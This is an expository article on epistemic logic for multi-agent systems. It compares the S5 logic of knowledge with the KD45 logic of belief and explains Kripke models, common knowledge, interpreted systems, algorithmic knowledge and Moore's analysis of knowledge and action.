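# Knowledge and belief in logics for multi-agent AI systems: why S5 prevailed and what belief requires

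## Knowledge and belief as logical operators: S5 and KD45

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It provides a formal language in which a statement such as "Ann knows that Bob does not know the date" becomes a formula, and mathematical models in which that formula is true or false. Philosophers developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly with a single knower in mind. Economists, linguists and computer scientists later adopted it to study groups, such as those in a bargaining session or a computer network, where each participant has to take account of what the others know. These participants are called agents. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, the standard computer-science textbook on the subject, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) count negotiators, robots, and even wires and message buffers as agents.

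Today's approach goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the first book-length treatment of the subject. Hintikka explained knowledge and belief using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be.

A person can believe something false but cannot know it. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, therefore has an axiom that whatever is known is true, which the usual logic of belief, KD45, lacks. People who analyse multi-agent systems have mostly used S5. Fagin and colleagues assume it through most of their book, and Herzig (2017), in the lecture slides *Epistemic logics*, calls it inadequate for human agents but widely accepted in artificial intelligence. The drawbacks of that preference can be seen in what the axiom does inside a model.

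### Worlds, arrows and the truth clause

Suppose an agent is walking through San Francisco on a sunny day and has no news of the weather in London. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of a book by Fagin and colleagues, uses this example to explain the central idea that an agent knows whatever holds in every world it considers possible, meaning every world that fits its information. It is sunny in San Francisco in all of these worlds, so the agent knows that it is sunny there. It is sunny in London in some of them and raining in others, so the agent does not know whether it is sunny in London.

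A Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke, makes the idea exact. It has three parts:

- a non-empty set of possible worlds;
- for each agent, an accessibility relation, which is a set of arrows between worlds (an arrow from w to v means that at w the agent considers v possible);
- a valuation, which settles for each basic fact p the worlds at which p is true.

"Not", "and" and "or" work at each world as they do in ordinary logic. Only the attitudes need a new rule. Write Bφ for "the agent believes φ" and Kφ for "the agent knows φ", with a subscript where there are several agents. The truth clause is then:

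**Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v to which the agent's arrows lead from w.**

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives a single clause for Kφ, covering "knows (or believes)", and leaves it to the context which attitude the operator stands for. Since the clause is the same for both attitudes, any difference between them must lie in the arrows between worlds.

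The clause also applies to formulas that already contain an attitude, so it can handle agents who think about each other. For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 each hold one card from a deck of three, A, B and C, and the remaining card lies face down. There are six worlds, one for each deal. In the world (A, B), where agent 1 holds A and agent 2 holds B, agent 1 considers (A, B) and (A, C) possible. If (A, C) were the real deal, agent 2 would hold C and consider (B, C) possible. The model therefore has to include (B, C) to represent what agent 2 might be thinking from agent 1's point of view, even though agent 1 sees an A and can rule that world out.

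### Five axioms and what makes them valid

An axiom is valid for a kind of model if it is true at every world of every such model. Five axioms matter here, and in them the box □ stands for either K or B.

- **K:** □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). This needs no condition on the arrows. If φ and "φ implies ψ" both hold at every world the arrows reach, ψ holds at all of them too.
- **T:** □φ → φ. The arrows must be *reflexive*: every world points to itself. What holds at every world reached from w then holds at w, because w is one of them.
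- **D:** □φ → ¬□¬φ. The arrows must be *serial*: every world has at least one outgoing arrow. At the world where that arrow ends, φ and ¬φ cannot both hold.
- **4:** □φ → □□φ. The arrows must be *transitive*: if w points to v and v points to u, then w points to u. Any world two steps away is also one step away, so φ already holds there.
- **5:** ¬□φ → □¬□φ. The arrows must be *Euclidean*: if w points to both v and u, then v points to u. If φ fails at some u that w points to, every world v that w points to also points to u, so □φ fails at v.

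Under axiom T, the truth axiom, whatever an agent knows is true. Axiom D is weaker and rules out only believing a contradiction. Without it, a world could have no outgoing arrows. Every formula would then hold vacuously at all the worlds reached from it, and the agent there would believe everything, including contradictions. Under the introspection axioms, an agent is aware of whether it knows or believes something, both when it does (axiom 4) and when it does not (axiom 5).

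S5 consists of K, T, 4 and 5, and KD45 of K, D, 4 and 5. T implies D, because a world that points to itself has an outgoing arrow. S5 is therefore KD45 plus the truth axiom, T, and every theorem of KD45 is a theorem of S5. T and 5 together also make every arrow run both ways, because if w points to v and to itself, the Euclidean property requires v to point back to w. Transitivity follows as well, so 4 is redundant in S5. In *Completeness and Complexity*, the third chapter of their book, Fagin and colleagues prove that the theorems of S5 are exactly the formulas valid in all models with reflexive, symmetric and transitive arrows, and that the theorems of KD45 are exactly those valid in all models with serial, transitive and Euclidean arrows.

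Not everyone agrees that real knowledge obeys these axioms. Almost everyone accepts T, but axiom 5 is more disputed, and Hintikka was among those who rejected it for knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) reconstructs the argument, a situation in which the agent has learned something more is possible from the agent's present situation. But the present situation is no longer possible from the better-informed one, so the accessibility relation is not symmetric. Fagin and colleagues take no side in the dispute. They doubt that there is one true notion of knowledge and choose S5 because it suits many of their applications.

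For belief, there is a little more freedom over whether to include D, the consistency axiom. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, Friedman and Halpern treat belief as introspective but open to error, and accept either KD45 or K45, which omits D.

### Cells, and worlds that point into them

Reflexive, symmetric and transitive arrows divide the worlds into cells. Each world has arrows to every world in its cell, including itself, and to no world outside the cell. In the card game, agent 1 has three cells of two worlds each, one for each card it might hold. Arrows form this pattern whenever information alone determines what an agent considers possible. Two worlds share a cell when the agent has the same information in both. The same reasoning applies when a designer computes what a program knows from the state of its memory.

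In a KD45 model, each world w points to a set of worlds S. Seriality guarantees that S is not empty. By the Euclidean property, every world in S points to every world in S, including itself. Transitivity prevents any arrow from leaving S. So S looks like an S5 cell, except that w need not belong to it. For a single agent, a KD45 model therefore reduces to the real world and a non-empty set of worlds the agent considers possible, which may or may not include the real one.

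*Completeness and Complexity* gives the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes drugs. Harry is drug-free in every world Fred considers possible, and Fred would claim to know that he is. But Harry does take drugs, so the actual world is not one of the worlds Fred considers possible.

With a single basic fact p, Herzig lists four situations under S5: p is true and the agent knows it, p is false and the agent knows it, p is true and the agent is undecided, or p is false and the agent is undecided. KD45 adds two in which the agent is wrong, believing ¬p when p is true or p when it is false, for a total of six. For one agent and two basic facts, the general formulas in *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) give 32 situations under S5 and 60 under KD45. The ratio approaches two as facts are added, because about half of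 the sets of worlds an agent might consider possible leave out the real one. With two or more facts, a modeller who chooses S5 therefore excludes nearly half of the situations KD45 can describe, all of them ones in which the agent is wrong about something.

### A false belief in two worlds

The smallest model of a false belief has two worlds and one basic fact, p, which is false at the actual world, w, and true at the other world, v. The agent has two arrows, one from w to v and one from v to itself.

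Each world has an outgoing arrow, so the arrows are serial. They are also transitive and Euclidean, so this is a KD45 model. The only arrow from w leads to v, where p is true, so by the truth clause the agent believes p at w. But p is false at w, so Bp ∧ ¬p is true there and the truth axiom fails. The agent's introspection still works. It also believes p at v, so at w it believes that it believes p. Herzig draws the same kind of arrow for a child who has mud on its forehead but is sure that it does not.

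To turn this into a model of knowledge, w must point to itself. What happens next depends on the other arrows.

| Arrows | Logic | Agent at w (p false) | Agent at v (p true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w→v, v→v | KD45 | believes p, wrongly | believes p, rightly |
| w→w, w→v, v→v | neither: axiom 5 fails | undecided about p | knows p |
| w→w, w→v, v→w, v→v | S5 | undecided about p | undecided about p |
| w→w, v→v | S5 | knows that p is false | knows p |

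Adding the arrow from w to w removes the false belief, because the agent now considers a world possible in which p is false. It also breaks negative introspection. At w the agent does not know p, but it considers v possible, and at v it does know p, so at w it does not know that it does not know p. Axiom 5 restores negative introspection by requiring an arrow from v back to w. With that arrow, the agent loses its true belief in p at v, so it has no opinion about p at either world.

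The alternative is to delete the arrow from w to v, which leaves two separate cells and an agent who is right in both worlds. An S5 model can therefore represent the agent only as ignorant or well-informed, not as mistaken.

The missing arrow from w to itself matters only because the facts differ between the two worlds. Fagin and colleagues point out that if p is true at both w and v, with the original two arrows, every theorem of S5 holds in the model. The arrows in a KD45 model allow false beliefs, but whether the agent has one depends on the facts at each world.

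### Why the agent cannot notice

In KD45, an agent believes that each of its beliefs is true. That is, B(Bφ → φ) is a theorem for every φ, with a three-line proof.

1. Suppose w points to v. Apply the Euclidean property to that arrow taken twice: w points to v and w points to v, so v points to v.
2. Since v points to itself, whatever the agent believes at v is true at v. So Bφ → φ holds at v.
3. The world v was any world reached from w, so Bφ → φ holds at all of them, and at w the agent believes it.

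The truth axiom can therefore fail at the actual world, but not at any world the agent considers possible. In the two-world model, the agent's arrows from w and v lead to the same place, so it has the same beliefs at both, about p and about its own mind. Those beliefs are all correct at v, but one of them is wrong at w. The agent cannot believe "p is false, and I believe p", although this correctly describes its error at w. To believe it, the agent would need to reach a world where p is false and it believes p. But every world it reaches has an arrow to itself, so if it believes p there, p is true there.

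A second agent can recognize that a's belief is false. If agent a has the arrows of the two-world model and agent b can tell the worlds apart, then b's arrows lead only from w to w and from v to v. At w, b knows that p is false and that a believes p. Agent a is also wrong about b, because b believes p in the only world a considers possible, so a believes that b agrees. The modeller is at least as well placed as b to judge a's beliefs, since the modeller decides which world is actual. Herzig calls this the external perspective of the logic of belief, in which a bare φ means that φ is objectively true.

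An artificial agent of this kind therefore cannot find out by introspection whether S5 or KD45 describes it correctly. Someone with access to the facts has to establish that.

Belief in KD45 is also very strong. Herzig describes it as conviction, and a person who says "some of my opinions are surely mistaken" does not fit the logic. Reading "believes" as "thinks more likely than not" would be more modest, but an agent could then believe two things without believing their conjunction, which KD45 rules out. Before the roll of a fair die, "at most four" and "at least three" each have probability two thirds, but their conjunction has probability one third.

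### Perfect reasoners

Apart from the truth axiom, S5 and KD45 are nearly the same. Both grant full introspection. For a single agent, any formula in either logic can be rewritten without nesting one attitude inside another, as *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* notes, because "I believe that I believe p" adds nothing to "I believe p". This doesn't work with two or more agents, since what a believes about b's beliefs is separate from what b believes. Deciding whether a formula is true in some model is equally hard for both logics, at least in the basic language of individual attitudes.

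They also share their best-known defect, *logical omniscience*. Everything an agent believes is true at every world it considers possible, and so is everything that follows from those beliefs. The agent therefore believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, however remote, and every logical truth. Herzig illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, an agent who knows the axioms already knows the conjecture. Similarly, a logically omniscient eavesdropper who holds a very large number would already know its prime factors, whereas RSA encryption depends on the assumption that an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work them out.

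No choice of arrows removes logical omniscience, because axiom K holds for all of them. Hintikka recognized in 1962 that this differs from the ordinary use of "know", and later proposed adding "impossible" worlds, in which a contradiction that the agent has failed to spot can be true. Another response is to use "know" in a weaker sense. In *A Model for Knowledge*, Fagin and colleagues suggest that omniscience may be reasonable if "the agent knows φ" means only that φ follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out.

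That reading suits knowledge better than belief. Everything that follows from truths is true, so an S5 agent's extra conclusions are true even if the agent never drew them. A KD45 agent that falsely believes p is also committed to every consequence of p, many of which may be false.

### Common knowledge

Ann emails Bob the date of a dinner, and Bob reads the message. Both now know the date, but Ann does not know that Bob knows, since he might not have opened it. Bob replies and Ann reads the reply, but Bob does not know that she has read it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use this exchange to show that each further email adds one layer of "knows that the other knows" and leaves the next missing, while a phone call supplies all the layers at once.

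Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ. The group has *common knowledge* of φ, written Cφ, when every formula in the infinite sequence Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ, … holds. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the notion in his study of conventions. A driver who knows that red means stop is still not safe, because another driver may not know it.

The definition looks infinite, but in a model it comes down to following arrows. **Cφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world that one can reach from w by a path of one or more arrows, whichever members of the group the arrows belong to.**

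The muddy children puzzle illustrates the test. Three children can see one another's foreheads but not their own, and the first and third have mud on theirs. Every child can see at least one muddy forehead, so everyone knows that somebody is muddy. But the first child considers it possible that only the third is muddy. In that world, the third child would see two clean foreheads and consider it possible that nobody is muddy. A world where "somebody is muddy" is false can therefore be reached in two arrows, so the statement is not common knowledge. When their father announces that somebody is muddy, every child already knows it, but the announcement removes every path to that world. If he then repeatedly asks whether they know if their own foreheads are muddy, all three answer no the first time and the two muddy children answer yes the second time. Without the announcement, all three could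 keep answering no however many times he asked.

As Fagin and colleagues note, the path test works however the arrows are arranged, so replacing K with B in the definition gives common belief. Under S5, anything that is common knowledge is true, but common belief can be false. If two agents both have the arrows of the two-world model, p is common belief between them at w even though p is false there.

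## Interpreted systems: knowledge as what an agent's state guarantees

The modeller draws the arrows in a Kripke model, and to get S5 draws them so that the worlds fall into cells. A critic can always ask why the arrows should look like that. Computer scientists who use S5 can answer that their arrows follow from their description of the states that the parts of a system can be in.

Engineers already talk this way when they analyse networks. One might say that, at the end of round 5, process 2 does not know that process 3 is faulty. According to Fagin and colleagues, the speaker often means only that process 2 could be in exactly the same state if process 3 were working. This matters to the engineer because a program can act only on the information in its own state. If process 2's state is the same in both cases, no program running on it can respond to the fault, whether or not process 2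 has anything like opinions.

### States, runs and points

The textbook definition has several layers:

- An agent's *local state* is all the information it has access to at a moment.
- A *global state* lists the local state of every agent, together with the state of the environment, which covers everything else that matters, such as messages in transit.
- A *run* is one complete history, which assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on.
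- A *point* is a run together with a time.
- A *system* is a non-empty set of runs, one for each way things could go.
- An *interpreted system* adds a rule for which basic facts are true in each global state.

The points serve as possible worlds, and an agent's arrows join any two points at which its local state is the same. So:

**Agent i knows φ at a point if and only if φ is true at every point of the system where i has the same local state.**

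Most of the work in modelling a system is deciding what to put in each agent's local state. A poker player's state might contain the cards in hand, the bets so far, and the fact that Alice likes to bluff. Fagin and colleagues ask whether it should also contain the player's unhappy childhood, and admit that they have no general rule. The choice is usually easier for a computer process, because the modeller can inspect its variables and the messages it has received. The modeller must also decide whether to include the time, since the clock that numbers the points is outside the system and an agent knows the time only if its local state records it.

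Suppose a sender has one bit to pass to a receiver over a line that may lose any message. The sender sends the bit every round until an acknowledgment arrives. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends an acknowledgment every round. The receiver's local state is "nothing yet", "0" or "1". The sender's local state is its bit, plus a mark if an acknowledgment has arrived.

At every point where the receiver's state is "1", the sender's bit is 1, so the receiver knows the bit. The sender's state is marked only in runs where the receiver already has the bit, so a marked sender knows that the receiver knows it. But the receiver's state stays the same whether or not an acknowledgment gets through, so the receiver never knows that the sender can stop. Having the receiver record that the sender has gone quiet would not help, because the line might be losing the sender's messages. Software called a model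 checker can check each of these claims against a list of runs.

Researchers still use this definition routinely. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies it to processes that must agree on a value. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a wiring diagram connects the agents, and an agent cannot distinguish two global states if its input wires carry the same values in both.

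### Why the S5 axioms follow

Two points match if the agent has the same local state at both. Every point matches itself, if one point matches another then the second matches the first, and two points that match a third match each other. Sameness of local state is therefore reflexive, symmetric and transitive, which is all that S5 requires.

The truth axiom holds, as in any S5 model, because the actual point is among those the agent considers possible. The introspection axioms hold because whether an agent knows φ depends only on its local state. The agent therefore knows φ either at every point that shares that state or at none of them, so it knows whether it knows φ.

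This derivation does not assume that agents reflect on their own minds, so even a message buffer satisfies both introspection axioms in this sense. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), accept that philosophers have good reasons to dispute S5 as a logic of human knowledge, but call its axioms uncontroversial for this external notion, which a designer applies to a machine from outside. Hintikka's objection to axiom 5 concerns a different notion of knowledge, so it does not affect the result, and the result is no evidence that people know when they do not know something.

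The derivation depends on the designer including the actual course of events among the system's runs. *Communication Modalities* (2024) likewise notes that an agent's local state determines what it knows, but only given prior assumptions about the whole system.

A knowledge base, a program that stores facts and answers queries about them, shows how much can be built into those assumptions. In the textbook's simplest version, a user tells the program only true statements about a world that does not change. The program's local state is the list of statements so far. It knows a further statement about the world exactly when that statement follows from the list, and everything it knows is true because the system contains no run in which the user tells it something false. If a real user lies, the real history is not one of the system's runs. The program may then answer "yes" to a falsehood, although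 the truth axiom still holds throughout the model. Because an S5 analysis does not allow the agent to be mistaken, it has to attribute the error to the designer's choice of runs.

### A robot whose sensor errs by at most one

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) illustrates interpreted systems with a robot on an endless straight track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. The robot starts at 0, and at each time step it either stays where it is or moves forward one position. Its imperfect sensor may read q − 1, q or q + 1 when the robot is at position q. The robot has to stop in the goal region {2, 3, 4}.

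Suppose first that the robot never stops and that its local state is just the current reading. When the sensor reads s, the robot must be at s − 1, s or s + 1, and each of these positions that exists is where the robot is in some run with that reading. To work out what the robot knows, we compare these positions with the goal region.

| Reading | Positions the robot considers possible | Is it in {2, 3, 4}? |
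|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | It knows that it is not |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | It does not know |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | It does not know |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | It knows that it is |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | It does not know |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | It does not know |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | It knows that it is not |

A reading of −1 can occur only at position 0, and a reading above 6 means the robot is past the goal region. So the robot knows it is in the region exactly when the sensor reads 3.

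In this sense, the robot knows that it is in the region exactly when its reading could not have occurred anywhere outside the region, whether or not the reading is accurate. At position 4, a reading of 3 is wrong, but the robot knows that it is in the region because that reading occurs only there. A reading of 2 at position 2 is accurate, but it could also have occurred outside the region, so the robot does not know that it is inside.

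What the robot knows also depends on what else its local state contains. If it has a clock, it can rule out positions beyond 4 at time 4, so a reading of 4 leaves only positions 3 and 4, and it knows that it has arrived. If it instead remembers its earlier readings, then after reading 4 and then 2 it knows that it is at 3. The second reading alone would allow positions 1, 2 and 3, but the first put the robot at 3 or beyond, and it never moves backward.

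*Theory Robot*, which treats this example in the proof assistant Isabelle, compares a robot that has only the current reading and a clock with one that remembers every reading. In this version, a stopped robot may start moving again. The robot without memory can keep switching between stopping and not stopping as its readings change, while the one with memory stops for good once it learns that it is in the region.

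The robot's knowledge also depends on its program. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's solution, the robot halts permanently at the first reading of 3 or more. Every possible reading at position 4 is at least 3, so the robot never reaches position 5. A reading of 4 now means the robot is at position 3 or 4, and a reading of 5 means it is at position 4. The robot therefore knows that it is in the region at readings 3, 4 and 5, although the track and the sensor have not changed.

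Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, find the same readings in a version with two robots that start at opposite ends of a track and have to meet without colliding. With the same sensor error, the robot that has to get to position 2 or beyond can halt at readings of 3, 4 or 5. They point out that what an agent knows determines its actions, which in turn affect what it knows. Anyone who writes programs that test for knowledge has to deal with this circularity.

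All of this depends on the limit on the sensor's error. If the sensor could show any number at any position, the robot could learn nothing about its position from a reading.

### Partitions in economics

Economists and game theorists use models with the same structure, which take their name from the game theorist Robert Aumann. These models contain no formulas. An *event* is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which it is raining in London. An agent's information is a *partition*, which divides the states into cells that do not overlap. If P(s) is the cell that contains state s, the event that the agent knows E is

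**K(E) = {s : P(s) ⊆ E}.**

The agent knows E at a state if the whole cell containing that state lies inside E. For the robot that never stops, a state is a position together with a reading, and each cell contains all the pairs with a given reading. The event "the robot is in the goal region" contains every pair whose position is 2, 3 or 4. Only the cell for reading 3 lies entirely inside this event.

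Every partition corresponds to exactly one equivalence relation, and Fagin and colleagues show how to translate models in both directions without changing what anyone knows. To test for common knowledge using partitions, we merge any of the agents' cells that overlap until no two do. An event is common knowledge at a state if the merged cell containing that state lies inside the event.

Economists assume that information divides the possible states into cells and that the actual state always belongs to the agent's own cell. S5 follows from that assumption whatever kind of agent is modelled, so the economists' use of S5 is not independent evidence for it.

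### Information without stored sentences

On an older view in artificial intelligence, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of a formal language, or if that sentence follows from others it encodes by the rules of a logic. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, called this the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach and considered it a very limited conception of machine knowledge. The alternative, the *situated-automata* approach, analyses how the states of a machine correspond to the states of its environment over time. The analyst uses logic to describe this correspondence, but the machine itself need not contain any logic.

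Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling turned this into a way of building agents, which Wooldridge's *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994) summarizes. The designer gives a compiler called RULER the meaning of the machine's inputs, some fixed facts and a description of how the world changes. For example, the designer might specify that it is raining whenever input bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet, and the compiler produces a circuit that does this. In the simplest case, the circuit could connect the output to bit 1.

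The finished circuit has no symbol for rain or wet ground. All the symbolic reasoning happened during compilation, so the circuit can respond within a fixed time. Even so, when the output bit is on, the circuit carries the information that the ground is wet, because the bit is never on when the ground is dry. Kaelbling (1993) argues in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* that storing symbols is often inefficient and that they are hard to keep correct, though a designer should sometimes prefer them.

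The two approaches can give different answers even for a machine that stores sentences. Consider a set of runs in which the user of the knowledge base always mentions p first if p is true. Fagin and colleagues note that a designer can build this kind of regularity into the set of runs. If the user begins with an unrelated fact q, then p must be false, because no run in which p is true begins that way. So the knowledge base knows that p is false, even though its memory contains only q, which doesn't logically imply "not p".

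The situated-automata definition therefore counts as knowledge everything that someone who knows the whole system could infer from the agent's state. This is the right way to judge whether a sensor, a message or a memory carries enough information for a task, but it is less clearly a measure of the information the agent itself can use.

### Laws of knowledge that S5 misses

The S5 axioms are true in every interpreted system. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi asked whether the axioms are also complete, meaning that they are enough to prove every general law of knowledge. The answer depends on the kind of system.

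Their example involves two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact p about the environment, such as whether it is raining in San Francisco. Alice does not know whether p is true. But she does know that if p is true, Bob knows it is true, and that if p is false, Bob does not know it is false.

S5 allows this, and three worlds are enough for a model. Let p be true at u, false at v and true at w. Alice cannot tell u from v, and Bob cannot tell v from w, but each can tell every other pair of worlds apart. At u, Bob knows p. At v, p is false, but Bob does not know this because he considers w possible. Alice considers both u and v possible, so she is in the state described.

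Now suppose that each robot first observes the weather for itself and that they then exchange honest messages, without ever forgetting anything. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi argue that Alice can never get into this state:

1. Suppose p is false. Then neither robot knows that it is false.
2. Bob could truthfully tell Alice, "I don't know p." Alice would then rule out the case in which p is true and Bob knows it, and would conclude that p is false.
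3. But the robots cannot discover that p is false just by talking, if neither had any knowledge of it beforehand. So p must be true.
4. The same reasoning applies at every point where Alice has the same information. So p is true at all of them and Alice knows p, which contradicts the description.

The argument does not work for every fact p. Let p be the statement that the communication line between the robots is working. Alice sends "Hello" and the message arrives, so Bob knows p. Alice cannot tell whether it arrived, but she knows that if the line is working, Bob knows it is, and that if the line is down, Bob cannot tell whether it is down or she has sent nothing. This is the state that the argument seemed to rule out. Step 2 fails here because if p is false, the line is down and Bob's "I don't know p" cannot reach Alice.

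Suppose now that Bob has a separate line to Alice that never fails, and that p concerns only the line from Alice to Bob. Alice can get into the same state by sending "Hello", and this time Bob's message would reach her, so step 2 holds. But step 3 fails, because talking can now reveal something that neither robot knew anything about beforehand. When "Hello" arrives, Bob learns that p is true.

Forgetting has a similar effect. Suppose Alice knows that if p is true, Bob will always remember it, but if p is false, he might forget. Bob tells her that he knows whether p is true, and then that he does not know that p is false. Alice cannot tell whether p is true or Bob has forgotten that it is false.

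The general result concerns systems in which the agents never forget, they start from separate observations of an environment that stays the same, and the environment has no influence on what happens afterwards. It uses *distributed knowledge*, written D, which is what a group could work out by pooling everything its members know. For any complete description e of the environment, such a system obeys a further law:

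**D¬e → K₁¬e ∨ … ∨ Kₙ¬e**

If the agents' pooled information rules out e, then at least one agent can rule it out alone. Suppose no agent can rule out e. Then each agent is in a state it could be in if e were the case. Since the agents made their observations separately, they could all be in those states at once while e is the case, so pooling does not rule out e either. This law fails at v in the three-world model. Alice's information leaves u and v possible, Bob's leaves v and w, and together they leave only v. The pair could therefore work out that p is false, though neither knows it.

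The model satisfies every axiom of S5, so S5 cannot prove the law. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi proved that S5, with the usual axioms for distributed knowledge, is complete for these systems once the law is added. They also proved that if any one of the three conditions is dropped and the other two are kept, S5 is complete without the law.

It is hard to say how often the extra law matters in practice. It holds for ideal sensors that observe something and then report to one another. But a machine with a finite number of states will generally forget, because never forgetting generally requires unlimited memory. The result gives S5's critics little support in the choice between knowledge and belief. Restricting the set of runs can add laws of knowledge but cannot make any of the old ones fail, so the truth axiom holds under every restriction.

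### Knowledge that an agent cannot compute

A more serious problem with ascribed knowledge is that an agent's program may respond to far less than its local state would allow. The knowledge base that has received only q may have no way to derive that p is false, even though its state guarantees it.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, who helped build the framework, raise this objection themselves in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). They defend ascribed knowledge as a tool for analysing systems, but call it insufficient when an agent has to act on what it knows. Such an agent must compute its knowledge, which requires a suitable algorithm and enough time to run it.

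They solve this by dividing the local state into an algorithm and the remaining data. The algorithm takes a formula and the data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". An agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of φ, written Xφ, if its algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. "No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false. "?" means that the algorithm cannot determine whether the agent knows φ.

Putting the algorithm in the local state specifies which algorithm the agent uses. Requiring only that some algorithm give the right answer would be too weak. For any single question about what an agent knows, either the algorithm that always returns "Yes" or the one that always returns "No" is correct, but an agent that does not know which to use has learned nothing. Including the algorithm in the local state also separates knowing how from knowing that. An expert and a novice at blackjack may have seen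 the same cards, and so have the same data, but the expert has a better algorithm.

Algorithmic knowledge avoids logical omniscience because an algorithm may return "Yes" for some facts and "?" for one of their consequences. But the algorithm may also return "Yes" for a falsehood, and Halpern and colleagues say that X, as defined, is a notion of belief. To get knowledge, they require the algorithm to be *sound*, meaning that it returns "Yes" only if the agent knows φ in the ascribed sense, and "No" only if the agent does not. With a sound algorithm, Xφ implies Kφ, which in turn implies φ.

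Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound. A *complete* algorithm never returns "?". If an algorithm is both sound and complete, algorithmic and ascribed knowledge coincide. Full completeness often can't be achieved, but a working program needs definite answers only to the queries it makes, in the states where it makes them.

Suppose the robot that never stops uses an algorithm to answer whether it is in the goal region. The algorithm is sound and complete if it returns "Yes" at a reading of 3 and "No" at every other reading. If it returns "?" at the other readings instead, it is still sound but no longer complete. An algorithm that returns "Yes" at 2, 3 and 4 to allow for sensor error is not sound, because at position 1 with a reading of 2, the robot would have algorithmic knowledge that it is in the region when it is not.

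The reply meets the objection, but it does not guarantee that the answers an agent computes and acts on are true. The truth axiom follows from the definition of ascribed knowledge, but it holds for computed answers only if someone shows that the algorithm is sound. Until then, those answers are beliefs. Showing soundness still requires ascribed knowledge, because that is the standard a sound algorithm has to meet.

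## Why correct action is analysed in terms of knowledge

Ascribed knowledge is the standard for a sound algorithm, and an agent's answers should meet it because the agent acts on them. An agent that lacks information may be unable to carry out a plan, and an agent that acts on a falsehood may do something its designer has forbidden. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the problem of missing information in the 1970s. Computer scientists who study networks later proved a theorem about forbidden acts.

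### Plans that need information

Almost anyone is physically able to dial the combination that opens a safe, but most people can't open the safe because they don't know the combination. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that the planning programs of the time ignored this difference. They assumed complete knowledge of the situation and treated an agent as able to achieve whatever some physically possible action would achieve.

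Moore's remedy was to require that the agent know what action to take. A course handout from the University at Buffalo (2003) gives the definition from the 1977 version of the theory, which amounts to this:

**An agent can bring about φ if and only if there is some action such that the agent knows that doing it would make φ true.**

The order of "there is" and "knows" matters. Suppose John considers three worlds possible, each with a different combination for a safe. In each world some action opens the safe, so he knows that there is an action that would work. But no single action opens it in all three worlds, so there is no action that he knows would work. If the combination is written on a piece of paper, he can plan to read the paper first, after which he will consider only one world possible and know which action opens the safe.

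The same analysis covers telephone calls and complex plans. In an example from *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, 1985), an agent knows that calling Smith means dialling Smith's number but does not know the number. A plan such as "if p is true do this, otherwise do that" describes one of two courses of action, and the agent has to know whether p is true to know which one.

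If the definition said "believes" instead of "knows", John would count as able to open the safe as soon as he became convinced of a wrong combination. The truth axiom rules this out, because if he knows that an action would open the safe, it would. This argument doesn't need negative introspection (axiom 5). The 1977 theory happens to satisfy S5, but in the 1980 version Moore required the arrows only to be reflexive and transitive, which allows axiom 5 to fail.

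### Why Moore chose knowledge

Moore explained the choice in a short note on belief. Moore wrote that the possible-worlds theory extends easily to belief if the actual world need not be among those the agent considers possible. One might even argue that belief is the more basic notion and that knowledge should be defined from it. Moore's philosophical reason for not doing so was that knowledge requires more than true belief, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires. For example, a compulsive gambler who is always sure that his number will come up does not know that it will, even on the rare occasions when he is right.

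The practical reason matters more for artificial intelligence. Moore wanted to study how actions change what an agent knows, and wrote that "while knowledge tends to be cumulative, belief does not". An agent that observes something or acts generally keeps what it knew and adds what it learned.

The Buffalo handout's rule for dialling a safe shows how this works. After acting, the agent considers a world possible if it matches what the agent now observes and the action could have produced it from a world the agent previously considered possible. Moore's example of a litmus test fits the same pattern. An agent does not know whether a solution is acid or alkaline, but knows that the paper will turn red in acid and blue in alkali. It dips the paper and sees red. Only the acid worlds lead to red paper, so the agent now knows that the solution is acid, although it cannot observe this directly.

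For knowledge, the rule always leaves at least one world, because the agent considered the actual world possible, so the actual outcome is among the results and matches the observation. But for belief, the rule can leave no worlds. If the agent was convinced that the solution was alkaline, every world it considered possible leads to blue paper. Observing red paper then eliminates them all, and by the truth clause the agent would believe everything.

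A theory of belief therefore has to specify which beliefs the agent gives up. Moore noted that the adjustment can spread through a structure of beliefs, that the agent may drop true beliefs that rested on false ones, and that it may refuse to accept the new information at all. A program whose plans involve another agent would also have to predict that agent's adjustments, usually without knowing which of its beliefs depend on which others. Moore called this an important area for research but did not pursue it.

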